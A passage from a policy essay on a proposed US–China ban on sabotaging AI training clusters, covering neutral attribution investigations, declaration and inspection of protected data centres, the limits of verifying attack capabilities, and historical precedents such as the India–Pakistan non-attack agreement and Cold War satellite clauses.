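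6. The customer records point to a small firm in Shanghai. The investigators ask China for the firm's bank records and for interviews with its staff. China can refuse, as Syria did.

7. Both governments receive a draft and have 30 days to reply. China can ask for more tests and extra time, so the ban should set a deadline that only the investigators can extend.

8. The experts publish their finding, their level of confidence and any minority opinions. China could block publication only if the ban required governments to approve it.

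Good drafting can remove the blocks at steps 3, 7 and 8. Refusals at steps 5 and 6 weaken a finding but need not prevent one. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. Britain could not search for evidence on Albanian territory, so the International Court of Justice allowed it to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, and held Albania responsible. A sabotage ban could include the same rule. If China refused to produce the Shanghai firm's bank records, investigators could take the refusal into account if other evidence already pointed to the firm. They should not infer guilt from a refusal alone, because a government might be protecting an unrelated secret.

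The first two steps are the hardest to fix. No treaty can force a company to report sabotage that nobody else has noticed, so the victim can block an investigation more reliably than the accused can, even though the system is meant to restrain attackers. Letting an accused state request an investigation as well would partly remedy this. If Washington publicly blamed Beijing, Beijing could ask the team in Geneva to examine the evidence, and Washington would have to produce it or explain why it would not.

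The consequences of the finding could depend on its strength. A finding of "reasonable grounds to believe" might be enough to require compensation, while a penalty for deliberate sabotage would need a much stronger one. In the Texas case, the investigators might be confident that the Shanghai firm planted the change but have only weak evidence that a ministry ordered it. If the ban made each state answerable for hackers on its territory, China could then owe compensation without a finding that it had attacked the United States.

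### Secrets, neutrality and speed

A neutral body would often need intelligence that governments keep secret. The UN's voluntary 2015 guidance recommends that states substantiate their accusations, but Shany and Schmitt point out that the United States and Britain deny any legal duty to disclose evidence. *Attribution*, published by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, lists six other states, including France and Germany, that regard attribution as a national decision they don't have to make public.

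Investigators can still use secret evidence to decide where to look. For example, an American official could privately suggest that they ask a particular hosting company about a particular week. If the company's records identified the customer, the investigators could publish those records without mentioning the tip. This method fails when the only proof of a government's role is an intercepted order. The investigators could read the intercept in private, but the accused government could not challenge it and would have no reason to accept a finding that depended on it. In that case, the investigators would do better to name the hackers and leave open whether the government was involved.

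Trade secrets are easier to protect. Davis and colleagues expect victims to cooperate, because they asked for the investigation, and would use confidentiality agreements to protect anything unrelated to the break-in. Those agreements might satisfy a bank but would not satisfy an AI laboratory, because the possible members that Davis and colleagues list include Microsoft and Huawei, which compete with such laboratories. The ban could exclude the laboratory's competitors from the team and require investigators to work on the laboratory's premises, taking away only the intruder's code, the relevant log entries and hashes of the checkpoints. The laboratory would still have to let a few outsiders read the sabotaged part of its training software, and they would learn how it worked.

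It is also hard to find experts whom both sides would trust. Davis and colleagues note that the security company FireEye received early money from the CIA's investment fund, and that critics have accused Kaspersky, a Russian company, of ignoring suspected Russian attacks. The problem is worse for AI because most of the people who understand the largest training clusters work for the American and Chinese companies that own them. The joint work by American and Chinese scholars published by the Carnegie Endowment found that the two countries differ over accountability and how to settle disputes, so they might disagree about the procedure as well as the choice of experts.

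Solving either problem doesn't require perfectly neutral individuals. Britain and Russia each put one of their own admirals on the 1905 commission and gave three outsiders the majority. A panel on AI sabotage could include former engineers from both countries under a chair from a third. The panel could also copy the OPCW's use of laboratories. Grindal and colleagues attribute much of the trust in the OPCW's forensic work to its independent laboratory and a network of more than 20 certified laboratories in different countries. Investigators could send identical copies of the malware and logs to teams in countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and Brazil. If all three teams independently reached the same conclusion, an accusation of American bias would be hard to sustain.

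Digital evidence is easier to share among several laboratories than a sarin sample, but also easier to fake. If an American company invented a log entry before handing over the file, every laboratory would analyse the same fake entry. Their agreement would show only that they had read the file correctly. Investigators would still need an independent source, such as the hosting company's own records, to check whether the evidence was genuine.

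The last difficulty is that investigations can take years, and a government that has lost a training run, and perhaps its lead over a rival, will not wait that long. The UN–OPCW mechanism took less than seven months to reach its finding on Khan Shaykhun, but the later team reported on Ltamenah after three years and on Douma after almost five. Russian-backed forces shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in July 2014, and the council of the UN's civil aviation agency did not rule against Russia until May 2025.

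The investigators could first report on the cause, which is the most urgent question, perhaps within two weeks, and leave the culprit for later. The crisis would be over if a chip had simply worn out, and even if the cause was sabotage, the victim would have neutral confirmation of the damage and some reason to wait for the culprit to be identified, which is the delay Martens hoped to create. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that two weeks is realistic when the victim cooperates, since the company's staff reconstructed the intrusion within hours, although they could not name the operator.

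## Declaring and inspecting the protected sites

Investigators can explain a failure faster if they have records of the site from before it failed. In the Texas case, the team from Geneva might already have an inventory of the cluster's chips, photographs of its cooling plant and a year of power readings, which it could compare with what it found after the complaint. Without those records, it would have to rely on the owner's account of what had been there. Monitoring before an attack can supply the records and confirm that a site is what its owner says it is, but it cannot confirm that a rival lacks the means to attack the site, because attack software is too easy to hide and copy.

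Researchers have mostly studied AI inspections as a way to verify limits on AI rather than bans on sabotage. Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how governments could check each other's compliance with such limits in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, covered similar rules, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrated on detecting unauthorised development. A state that breaks such rules has a strong reason to hide its chips, so inspectors have to worry about secret data centres, which Scher and Thiergart doubt anyone could find reliably.

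A sabotage ban is easier to inspect in this respect because the owner of a cluster is the possible victim, and an owner that keeps its cluster off the list mainly gives up its own protection. Inspectors could therefore check only the declared sites. They also would not need to know what model the owner was training or on what data. That matters because Scher and Thiergart think governments may one day guard AI code as closely as the location of nuclear weapons.

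### What a declaration would contain

Under a ban with a list, each government would give the neutral body the location and boundary of every site it wanted protected. It would also list the owner, the approximate number of AI chips, the power capacity, and the substation, generators and chillers that serve only that site, and would update the entry when any of these changed. A dated list would prevent an attacker from claiming, as it can under the UN norm on critical infrastructure, that it did not know the ban covered the site. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear installations for decades, so the procedure is familiar.

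The main risk is that governments would declare too many sites. A government could register a military command centre as a training cluster to shield it from attack, or list every data centre in the country. The rival would then want proof that each listed building contained thousands of AI chips. Several kinds of monitoring could help provide it. The times in the table are rough estimates that Scher and Thiergart made in November 2024, assuming strong political support. The exception is the entry on power readings, which is based on the research problems that Baker and colleagues list.

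| Measure | What it shows | What a rival could learn | Time until ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared list | Which sites the ban covers, and since when | Which buildings the owner values most | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment, visible damage | Little that its own satellites miss | Under 1 year |
| Power readings | Whether the site is running and when it stopped | The size and timing of training runs | Meters exist; identifying the work needs research |
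| Chip counts on site | Whether the declared chips are there | The number and type of chips | Under 1 year |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | The region in which each chip operates | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-evident seals and packaging | Whether someone has opened the equipment | Little, unless the seal also transmits data | 1–5 years |
| Monitors at the gates | What enters and leaves | Deliveries, repairs and staff routines | Under 2 years |

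### Watching from outside

A site that uses 100 megawatts is hard to hide because it needs a large substation and rows of cooling equipment, both visible from space. A neutral body could buy satellite images of every listed site each month without asking the owner's permission. After a missile strike or a fire, the images would show what had stood there and roughly when the damage occurred.

Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and may not even distinguish a data centre from a factory, although the cooling equipment may help. Baker and colleagues treat such images only as a supplement to stronger methods. The difference between AI and ordinary data centres would hardly matter for a sabotage ban that protected every data centre above a certain size, whatever its use. A more serious weakness is that satellite images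 cannot show whether the weights in a cluster have been corrupted.

If an attacker disables the chips or the cooling, the site's power use drops, and a meter at the substation records the minute of the drop. An investigator could compare that time with the owner's logs. The meter would not detect an attack that left the chips computing wrong answers at full power.

The owner would pay for this evidence with information. Suppose the readings show a site using a steady 140 megawatts for 90 days. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site is running about 100,000 chips. An Nvidia H100, a chip on sale since 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Over the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, the cluster performs about

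100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

A rival that knew the type of chip could thus estimate the size of the training run from the electricity meter, and would know when it ended, perhaps months before the company announced a model. It would be less sure that the site had been training a model rather than running inference. Scher and Thiergart consider the two difficult to tell apart by power use alone, since an operator could run the training 20% slower to make it look like inference.

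The neutral body doesn't need to see these readings in normal times. The meter could store them in a sealed recorder on the site and send out only a daily hash of them. If the owner later filed a complaint, the owner would open the recorder, and investigators could use the hashes to check that nobody had changed the readings since the hashes were sent. The rival would learn nothing from the hashes, and the owner would decide whether a complaint was worth disclosing the readings.

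### Counting and locating chips

According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips, so each new chip could be registered at the factory by its identifier and tracked to a data centre. The millions of chips already in use are harder to find because nobody has kept a central record of them. Owners would have to declare them, and inspectors would have to check the declarations.

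Inspectors can check a declared inventory without counting every chip. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips and 5% of them are missing. If inspectors choose 60 entries from the inventory at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that all 60 are there is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The inspectors then have about a 95% chance of finding that at least one chip is missing, and this would be almost the same at a site ten times as large. The method fails if the owner can move chips from one hall to another ahead of the inspectors, so the inspectors need cameras or seals during the visit.

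A sabotage ban may not need even this much precision. A cluster with 95,000 chips deserves the same protection as one with 100,000, and inspectors mainly need to rule out an empty hall or a disguised headquarters. An exact register would also show Washington which American chips had reached Chinese clusters despite its export controls, and Beijing would hardly agree to that in exchange for a promise not to attack those clusters. Inspectors could avoid this problem by confirming only that a site held more than an agreed number of AI chips, without recording their make.

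A chip can also help prove its location remotely. A server sends it a message and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip answers a server in Dallas within five milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 500 kilometres of Dallas. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Using servers in several cities narrows the area further.

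The server must also know which chip answered, so the chip signs its answer with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could use a different machine in Dallas to sign answers while the real chip ran somewhere else. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand a determined state with physical access.

Proponents of the method see an advantage in its low precision, because it might reveal only a chip's general location. A general location can help a government tell whether chips have left the country. Under a sabotage ban, it is nearly useless as evidence about a particular building, since a chip within 500 kilometres of Dallas could be in any of dozens of data centres. A careful owner may also have disconnected its training cluster from the internet to keep intruders out, and would have to reconnect it for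 the test.

### Seals, sensors and inspectors

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a cabinet, but does not stop them. After suspected sabotage, an unbroken seal would suggest that the attacker worked remotely, while a broken one would cast suspicion on people with access to the building. But engineers at a large cluster would break many seals every week during routine repairs. Seals would work better on equipment that people seldom touch, such as the pump controllers and the switches in the substation. That equipment is also among the easiest to protect without exposing anything about the model.

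Sensors inside the cluster could provide much better evidence. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that both sides have vetted and that copy the data passing between chips. A separate computer would then check whether the data matched the owner's declared work. Under a sabotage ban, this copy could solve the problem fast16 exposed, that every computer in a facility can produce the same wrong answer. An intruder who had rewritten the developer's software and logs would also have to alter the copy, which would be on a machine outside the developer's network.

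Baker and colleagues conclude that states will probably be able to get around both these taps and features built into chips until there has been substantial research and testing. The data the taps copy would also be extremely sensitive, because a spy might be able to use it to reconstruct parts of the model. The owner would have to trust both the taps and the computer that analysed their data, because a rival with a hidden way into either could steal the model or corrupt the training run.

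Some proposed devices would be even more dangerous under a sabotage ban. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that surrounds a chip and a small secure processor, and might destroy the chip if it detects tampering. This makes sense for stopping an owner from evading limits on AI, but if every chip in a cluster had such an enclosure, an attacker who learned how to trigger a false tampering signal could destroy the whole cluster without a missile. Chips that need regular permission from a regulator to keep running have the same flaw, because whoever controls the permissions can stop the training run. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such enforcement action. A sabotage ban could instead use only equipment that records.

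Human inspectors need the least new technology. They could visit a listed site once or twice a year to sample the chips, photograph the power and cooling equipment, and interview staff. A government that refused a visit might have something to hide, and Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define refusal as a violation. A milder response under a sabotage ban would be to remove the site from the list of protected sites.

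Inspectors could also live beside the site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles, American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived near one in Utah. They checked what left the gates without needing to watch the production lines. Scher and Thiergart propose similar monitoring of data centres, so that nobody can secretly remove chips.

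Resident inspectors would be even more useful just after a failure. If engineers restarted the job, as ByteDance's often do, a team flying in from Geneva would find little left to examine. An inspector at the gate could seal any suspect machines the same day and keep them until someone decided whether to file a complaint. The inspector wouldn't have to enter the server halls or see any code. An attacker planning a missile strike might also hesitate to risk killing inspectors from neutral countries. But the owner would have to accept foreigners who could observe its deliveries, repairs and staff for years.

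### Why nobody can inspect the means of attack

Even if both countries had accepted all of this and inspectors had confirmed every site on both lists, the United States would still not know whether a Chinese unit had a program ready to wreck the cluster in Texas. The inspections would show only that a building in Inner Mongolia, for example, was a training cluster, as China claimed.

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts solved the problem with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, and each side could check the measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, recount this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and argue that nobody has a comparable way to detect in advance the harm a military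 AI system might do.

Attack software is at least as hard to measure, and much easier to hide. It gives off no radiation and needs no factory or test range. It fits on a memory stick, and a copy in another building works as well as the original. An inspector who searched every computer on a military base and found nothing would learn only that the program was not there that day.

A government that meant to keep its promise would still have a good reason to refuse the search. Many cyberattacks depend on a flaw that the owner of the target software has not noticed. If a government showed the flaw to an inspector and the information leaked, the owner would fix it. The attack would then stop working, and the government would also lose a tool for espionage, which a sabotage ban would still allow. Inspectors can count missiles, by contrast, without making them less dangerous.

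Counting a rival's skilled hackers used to be a better way to judge its capacity for attack than examining its programs. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on large cyberattacks, and that AI agents will ease it. If he is right, the number of hackers will become a steadily worse guide to how much damage a rival could do. The break-in at Hugging Face, which no team of hackers directed, gives his argument some support. It also shows how hard it is to combine an inspector's two tasks. The weights stored in a protected cluster may be a country's best attack tool, and inspectors could confirm that the cluster was genuine without learning whether someone would later order the model to attack a rival's cluster.

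Missiles and drones are easier to count, but armies keep them for many other purposes. The Shahed drones that hit Amazon's data centres could also have hit an airfield. Removing every weapon that could reach a data centre would mean disarming most of the world's air forces.

The same difficulty affects narrower promises. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), states are unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear weapons systems, because verification would remain daunting even with very intrusive measures. Inspectors would at least know which nuclear weapons systems to examine, but they would not know which systems to examine for attack software.

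In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* set out an American and a Chinese view of how the two countries could limit military uses of AI. The views came from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both experts from an unofficial US–China dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit red lines for nuclear systems, protections for energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

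These measures govern how a state behaves and what it tells its rival in a crisis. None would require either country to open a site or show its weapons. A large training cluster might count as strategically important infrastructure under Sisson's rule. The rule would forbid an AI system to attack such infrastructure on its own initiative, but a human could still order the same attack. An inspector could not check compliance beforehand, because the same software can run with or without a person's approval.

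Preparations for sabotage leave some evidence, mostly in the victim's own systems. A country can search its power and cooling controls for hidden access, and neutral experts could help at listed sites. A clean result would be reassuring only until a software update or stolen password gave an intruder another chance.

The other source is people who know about an attack plan. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among their methods, and point out that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a secret data centre with 500 staff has a less than 1% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of staying secret for the year, while a sabotage team of 20 has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰). The team's chance is probably even higher,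 because a government would choose its members for their loyalty. Methods that might expose a secret data centre could therefore easily miss a sabotage team.

### When a list of sites becomes a list of targets

Inspectors cannot remove the threat of sabotage, so every site an owner declares remains exposed to it. An attacker with a complete list would know which buildings mattered most to its rival and which substations and chillers served only those buildings. If the inspectors' drawings leaked too, the attacker might learn which single valve or cable it could disable to stop the whole cluster.

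Earlier inspections give owners reason to worry. In January 1999, American officials admitted to reporters that the United States had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked near its headquarters in The Hague. A body that held detailed plans of every large AI cluster would be at least as attractive a target.

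Monitoring may also encourage owners to make their clusters easier to destroy. Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating AI chips in a small number of facilities so that inspectors have fewer places to watch. This is sensible for verifying limits on AI, but under a sabotage ban it would let an attacker destroy more of a rival's computing power with each strike. A government that feared attack would rather spread its chips over many sites and accept the extra inspections.

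Openness also helps a state that relies on threats instead of a ban. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that mutual threats of sabotage can remain stable only if rivals can see each other's projects clearly and are able to sabotage them. Security would have to keep out terrorists without keeping out rival states. Under a ban, owners would want the rival to know where a cluster was but be unable to damage it. A government unsure whether the ban would last might fear giving its rival the visibility it would need to threaten sabotage later.

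The danger a list would add depends on what it contains. A rival's satellites have already photographed any site that uses hundreds of megawatts, and companies often announce such sites themselves. Listing their coordinates would therefore reveal little, though it would confirm which sites the owner values enough to protect. The list could include every data centre above 100 megawatts to avoid singling out those used for training. The owner could keep the floor plans, cable routes and cooling design on site, where inspectors could read but not copy them.

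Smaller sites are a harder case, especially those that store backup copies of the weights. A state could deposit a sealed list of them. For each site, it would write an entry, add a long random number, and give the neutral body only the hash of the two together. Without the random number, a rival could hash every likely address and look for a match. If someone attacked a site, the owner would reveal its entry and random number, and the neutral body could confirm that the site had been listed before the attack. Even someone who stole the body's entire database would learn only the number of sites.

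Sealed entries are harder to inspect. A government could seal the address of an army headquarters and claim protection for it after an attack. One remedy would be to let the neutral body choose a few entries at random each year for the owner to open and inspectors to visit. If four of 20 entries were false and the body opened three, it would have about a 51% chance of finding at least one false entry. Opening an entry would reveal the site, but the owner could move stored weights to another city within a day. Sealing makes less sense for a cluster of 100,000 chips, which the owner could not move that quickly.

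A rival also cannot avoid a building that it doesn't know about. An air force might bomb a warehouse for unrelated reasons and learn only when the owner revealed it afterward that the building had held a backup of the weights. The ban could require compensation for damage to any sealed site, but penalize an attack only if the owner had listed the site openly or investigators proved that the attacker knew what the building contained. Owners would have to choose, for each site, between keeping its location secret and having the stronger protection.

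## Earlier bans on attacking sensitive targets

Every January since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of the nuclear sites that each has promised not to attack, so each must choose between keeping a site secret and protecting it. Three other arrangements between rivals resemble a sabotage ban. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. In 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed not to engage in cyber theft for commercial gain, and in 2021 President Joe Biden gave the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, a list of 16 sectors that he wanted hackers to leave alone. The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, is the clearest case of a state breaking a ban that nobody verified, although it doesn't protect any sites.

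| Promise | What it forbade | Who checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 1988 | Destroying or damaging nuclear sites | Each state for itself | No confirmed deliberate attack, even in the fighting of May 2025 |
| US–Soviet arms treaties, 1972 | Interfering with monitoring satellites | Each state for itself, with a joint commission for doubtful cases | Accusations of jamming and dazzling, but no known destruction of a satellite |
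| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making or keeping biological weapons | Nobody | A vast secret Soviet programme |
| Obama–Xi, 2015 | Hacking to steal business secrets for companies | Each state for itself, and private security companies | Fewer detected intrusions, then an American finding of violations in 2018 |
| Biden's list, 2021 | Attacks on 16 sectors | The United States | No public Russian acceptance, and further attacks by criminals |

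No neutral third party routinely checked compliance with any of the five bans. They therefore show the circumstances in which rivals managed without such a body, but not directly how well one would work.

### Nuclear sites in India and Pakistan

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan received several intelligence reports that India might bomb its uranium enrichment plants. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart at an IAEA meeting in Vienna that Pakistan would respond to an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders publicly promised in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and their governments signed an agreement three years later. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reconstructs this history from declassified documents, news reports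 and interviews. This history suggests that the threat of retaliation came first and the agreement put an existing restraint into writing.

NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces the agreement's text, which is about a page long. Each state must refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations, and from encouraging anyone else to attack them. Each must also report the latitude and longitude of its sites every 1 January. The agreement has no inspectors, complaints procedure or penalties. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts, but India feared it would be used to introduce inspections, and Pakistan gave it up to finish the draft.

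Only the 1999 lists are public, and they give approximate locations, with coordinates in degrees and minutes but not seconds. Mehmood calculates that each entry places a site somewhere in a circle with a radius of three to six kilometres. The largest circle covers about 113 square kilometres, three-quarters the size of Washington, DC. For some sensitive sites, the two governments give only the nearest town. Mehmood also reads the agreement as allowing each side to leave sites off its list. This is a generous reading, because the text requires each party to report "its nuclear installations and facilities", which most people would take to mean all of them. But neither government has ever publicly accused the other of submitting an incomplete list, perhaps because both want the freedom to leave sites out.

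Vague coordinates are a compromise between an open list and a sealed one published only as hashes. For AI, they would help least with the sites that owners most need to hide. An air force can stay out of 113 square kilometres of desert around a large training cluster, but its satellites can already see the cluster. It could hardly promise to spare 113 square kilometres of Shanghai to protect one building that holds a backup of some weights.

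In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days, and Indian strikes hit an airbase at Sargodha. The Kirana Hills, about ten kilometres north of the base, are where Pakistan reportedly stores nuclear material underground, and people on social media soon claimed that India had struck the hills. An Indian air marshal, A.K. Bharti, denied it on 12 May. "Thank you for telling us that Kirana Hills houses some nuclear installations," he told reporters, according to The Wire, adding that India had not known. He may well have been joking, but if he was serious, Pakistan had either left the site off its list of nuclear sites or located it too vaguely for India to recognise.

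The story changed in August 2026, when India's former defence chief, General Anil Chauhan, said that India had sent many loitering munitions to look for radars around Sargodha. These drones circle in search of a target and then dive onto it. One that found nothing within its two hours of flight "must have come and hit one of those hills", he said, as quoted in The Week (2026). Pakistan's foreign ministry rejected this as well, saying that no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure had been compromised, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills* (2026).

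Chauhan was guessing at an explanation for smoke in some pictures, and even if he was right, India probably did not break the agreement. The agreement forbids actions "aimed at" causing damage, and a drone that has run out of flying time is not aimed at a nuclear store. People outside the two governments could establish strikingly little. India did not want to appear to have broken its promise and Pakistan did not want to look vulnerable, so both had a motive to deny a hit. The lists are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement covered the site. Some months before the fighting, Mehmood had raised the open question of whether a site missing from the lists is a legitimate target.

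The IAEA, the only neutral party to comment, stated that, based on the information available to it, no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation (The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025)). This eased the worst fear but did not establish what had hit the hills. No remote detector could provide even that much reassurance about whether an AI model's weights had been corrupted.

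Diplomats in Islamabad and New Delhi exchanged the new lists as usual on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting, according to the Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). It was the 35th exchange in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls the agreement the only bilateral instrument that the two countries have "unfailingly" implemented. But the ban on attacks is harder to verify than the exchange of lists. Mehmood concedes that nobody can verify from public sources whether either army has plans to attack the other's nuclear sites.

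**Did the agreement cause the restraint?** Toby Dalton, an American nuclear policy analyst, has argued that the exchange is largely symbolic and that deterrence protects the sites. Mehmood disagrees because he thinks that both armies load the coordinates into their weapons as places not to hit, and that commanders now need political permission before striking a nuclear site, which slows decisions in a crisis. Both effects would be useful, and an AI agreement could copy them, but he presumes the first and offers little evidence for the second. The agreement also failed to prevent at least one scare. In May 1998, on the eve of its nuclear tests, Pakistan feared a joint Indian and Israeli strike and summoned India's envoy. India replied that it stood by its treaty obligations, and Israel sent reassurances through the United Nations and the United States.

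On balance, the case supports the idea that reciprocity can sustain a ban without inspectors. India and Pakistan have spared each other's nuclear sites through a war in Kargil, an exchange of air strikes in 2019 and the fighting of 2025. But attacking a nuclear plant risks contaminating a region and provoking a nuclear war, so each side had strong reasons to hold back even without an agreement. Wrecking a training cluster would release no radiation and, unlike bombing a reactor, could be done secretly.

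Mehmood wants a separate agreement on cyberattacks, which the 1988 text does not mention. The words "any action" already seem to cover malware that breaks a centrifuge, but an explicit clause would settle the question. He also suggests that the two sides decide whether to tolerate cyber espionage that does not prepare for an attack. Hidden access raises much the same question for a sabotage ban.

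India proposed extending the agreement to cities and economic targets in 1994 and 1998, but Pakistan refused. Pakistan has a weaker army and many cities near the border, so it relies on being able to threaten Indian cities with nuclear weapons. In 1994 it offered to consider the idea if India pulled back troops, long-range aircraft and missiles, but India did not accept the offer. The narrower ban on attacking nuclear facilities survived partly because each side had roughly as much to lose under it. A US–China ban would have the same weakness as India's proposal if one country owned most of the world's training chips, because it would protect that country much more than the other.

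### The satellites that watched the missiles

The Soviet Union would not admit American inspectors in 1972, so both countries planned to check the first limits on nuclear missiles from space. They therefore had to protect the satellites. In Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, each side "undertakes not to interfere with the national technical means of verification" of the other (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library website). National technical means are a state's own monitoring systems, mainly satellites and radars. A companion agreement on offensive missiles contained the same promise, and both agreements also banned deliberately hiding weapons from the other side's monitoring.

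The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission instead of relying on a neutral judge. One American and one Soviet commissioner met privately in Geneva at least twice a year and could call extra sessions when something looked wrong. The commission's tasks included considering questions of "unintended interference" with monitoring. The U.S. Senate later printed the commission's rules together with a July 1979 State Department report on the disputes the two sides had raised.

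Some of those disputes ended when one side explained itself. In 1973 the Americans noticed unfamiliar silos at Soviet missile bases, which would have been a violation if they held missiles. The Soviets said the silos housed launch controls. American intelligence gradually agreed, and Washington closed the matter in 1977. Other disputes ended when the accused side quietly changed what it was doing. The Soviets complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view. The Americans insisted that the shelters only protected against the weather, but cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. When the Americans asked about a Soviet air defence radar that seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, the Soviets denied any breach, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

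In 1976, the Soviets admitted a breach before the Americans raised it. They had to dismantle 51 old launchers to make room for new ones on submarines, and had not finished 41 of them on time. They set a new date and agreed that no more of the new submarines would begin sea trials before then. The report may overstate the commission's success, because it came out while the Carter administration was asking the Senate to approve another arms treaty. Still, in the cases of the shelters and the launchers, a private complaint or admission changed what a superpower did.

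The Soviet Union appeared to break the promise about satellites in late 1975, when intense infrared light from its western territory dazzled American early-warning satellites and the press reported that the Soviets had used lasers. The US Defense Department concluded that the light came from fires at broken gas pipelines. If the United States had acted on the first reports, it would have accused the Soviet Union, or done worse, over an industrial accident.

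Real interference probably happened too. *Violating SALT*, published by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank hostile to these agreements, accused Moscow of jamming satellites that gathered data on its missile tests. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Thaw, U.S. Continues ‘Hosing’ of Soviet Satellites* reported on American attempts to interfere with Soviet satellites. One person told the newspaper that if the attempts had failed, it was because the equipment was too weak, "not because we didn't try". It is harder to say whether such acts broke the treaties. The promise covered satellites used for verification, but like some data centres, these satellites were dual-use, and one that counted missile silos could also find targets for a war.

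Several treaties that contained the promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites are no longer in force. Krepon, an American arms control analyst writing around 2010, found it in the treaties on medium-range missiles (1987), conventional forces in Europe (1990) and strategic arms (1991 and 2010), among others. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the medium-range treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if an early-warning satellite now goes blind, analysts could suspect that an attack has begun. A 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests, which Krepon called "long-forgotten", contains the same promise and may be one remaining legal basis for it. The treaty renews itself every five years unless a party ends it, but it protects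 satellites only as a means of monitoring nuclear tests.

This clause would transfer to AI almost word for word. A sabotage ban could forbid any interference with the monitoring equipment at a protected site, such as the sealed recorder on its power meter. An investigator who could not tell why a cluster had failed might still show that someone had broken into the recorder, which would itself be a breach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes building on the same principle after New START, with each side exposing its weapons to the other's satellites instead of admitting inspectors.

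The private commission would be a good model for the US–China incident channel, but it would work less well for covert sabotage. When the Soviets said that the new silos held launch controls, the Americans could keep photographing the silos until they were satisfied. If Beijing denied causing a failure at a training site in Texas, American satellites could not check the denial. Both superpowers also depended on their own satellites, so each knew that blinding the other's would invite the same in return. This supports relying on reciprocity, but only where both sides can detect a breach.

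### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, less than seven weeks before the ABM Treaty. The two treaties allow an unusually close comparison of arms control with and without verification. Satellites could monitor compliance with the missile limits. The convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors or other means of monitoring. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

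The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme was one of the largest violations of any arms control treaty and continued until the Soviet Union broke up.

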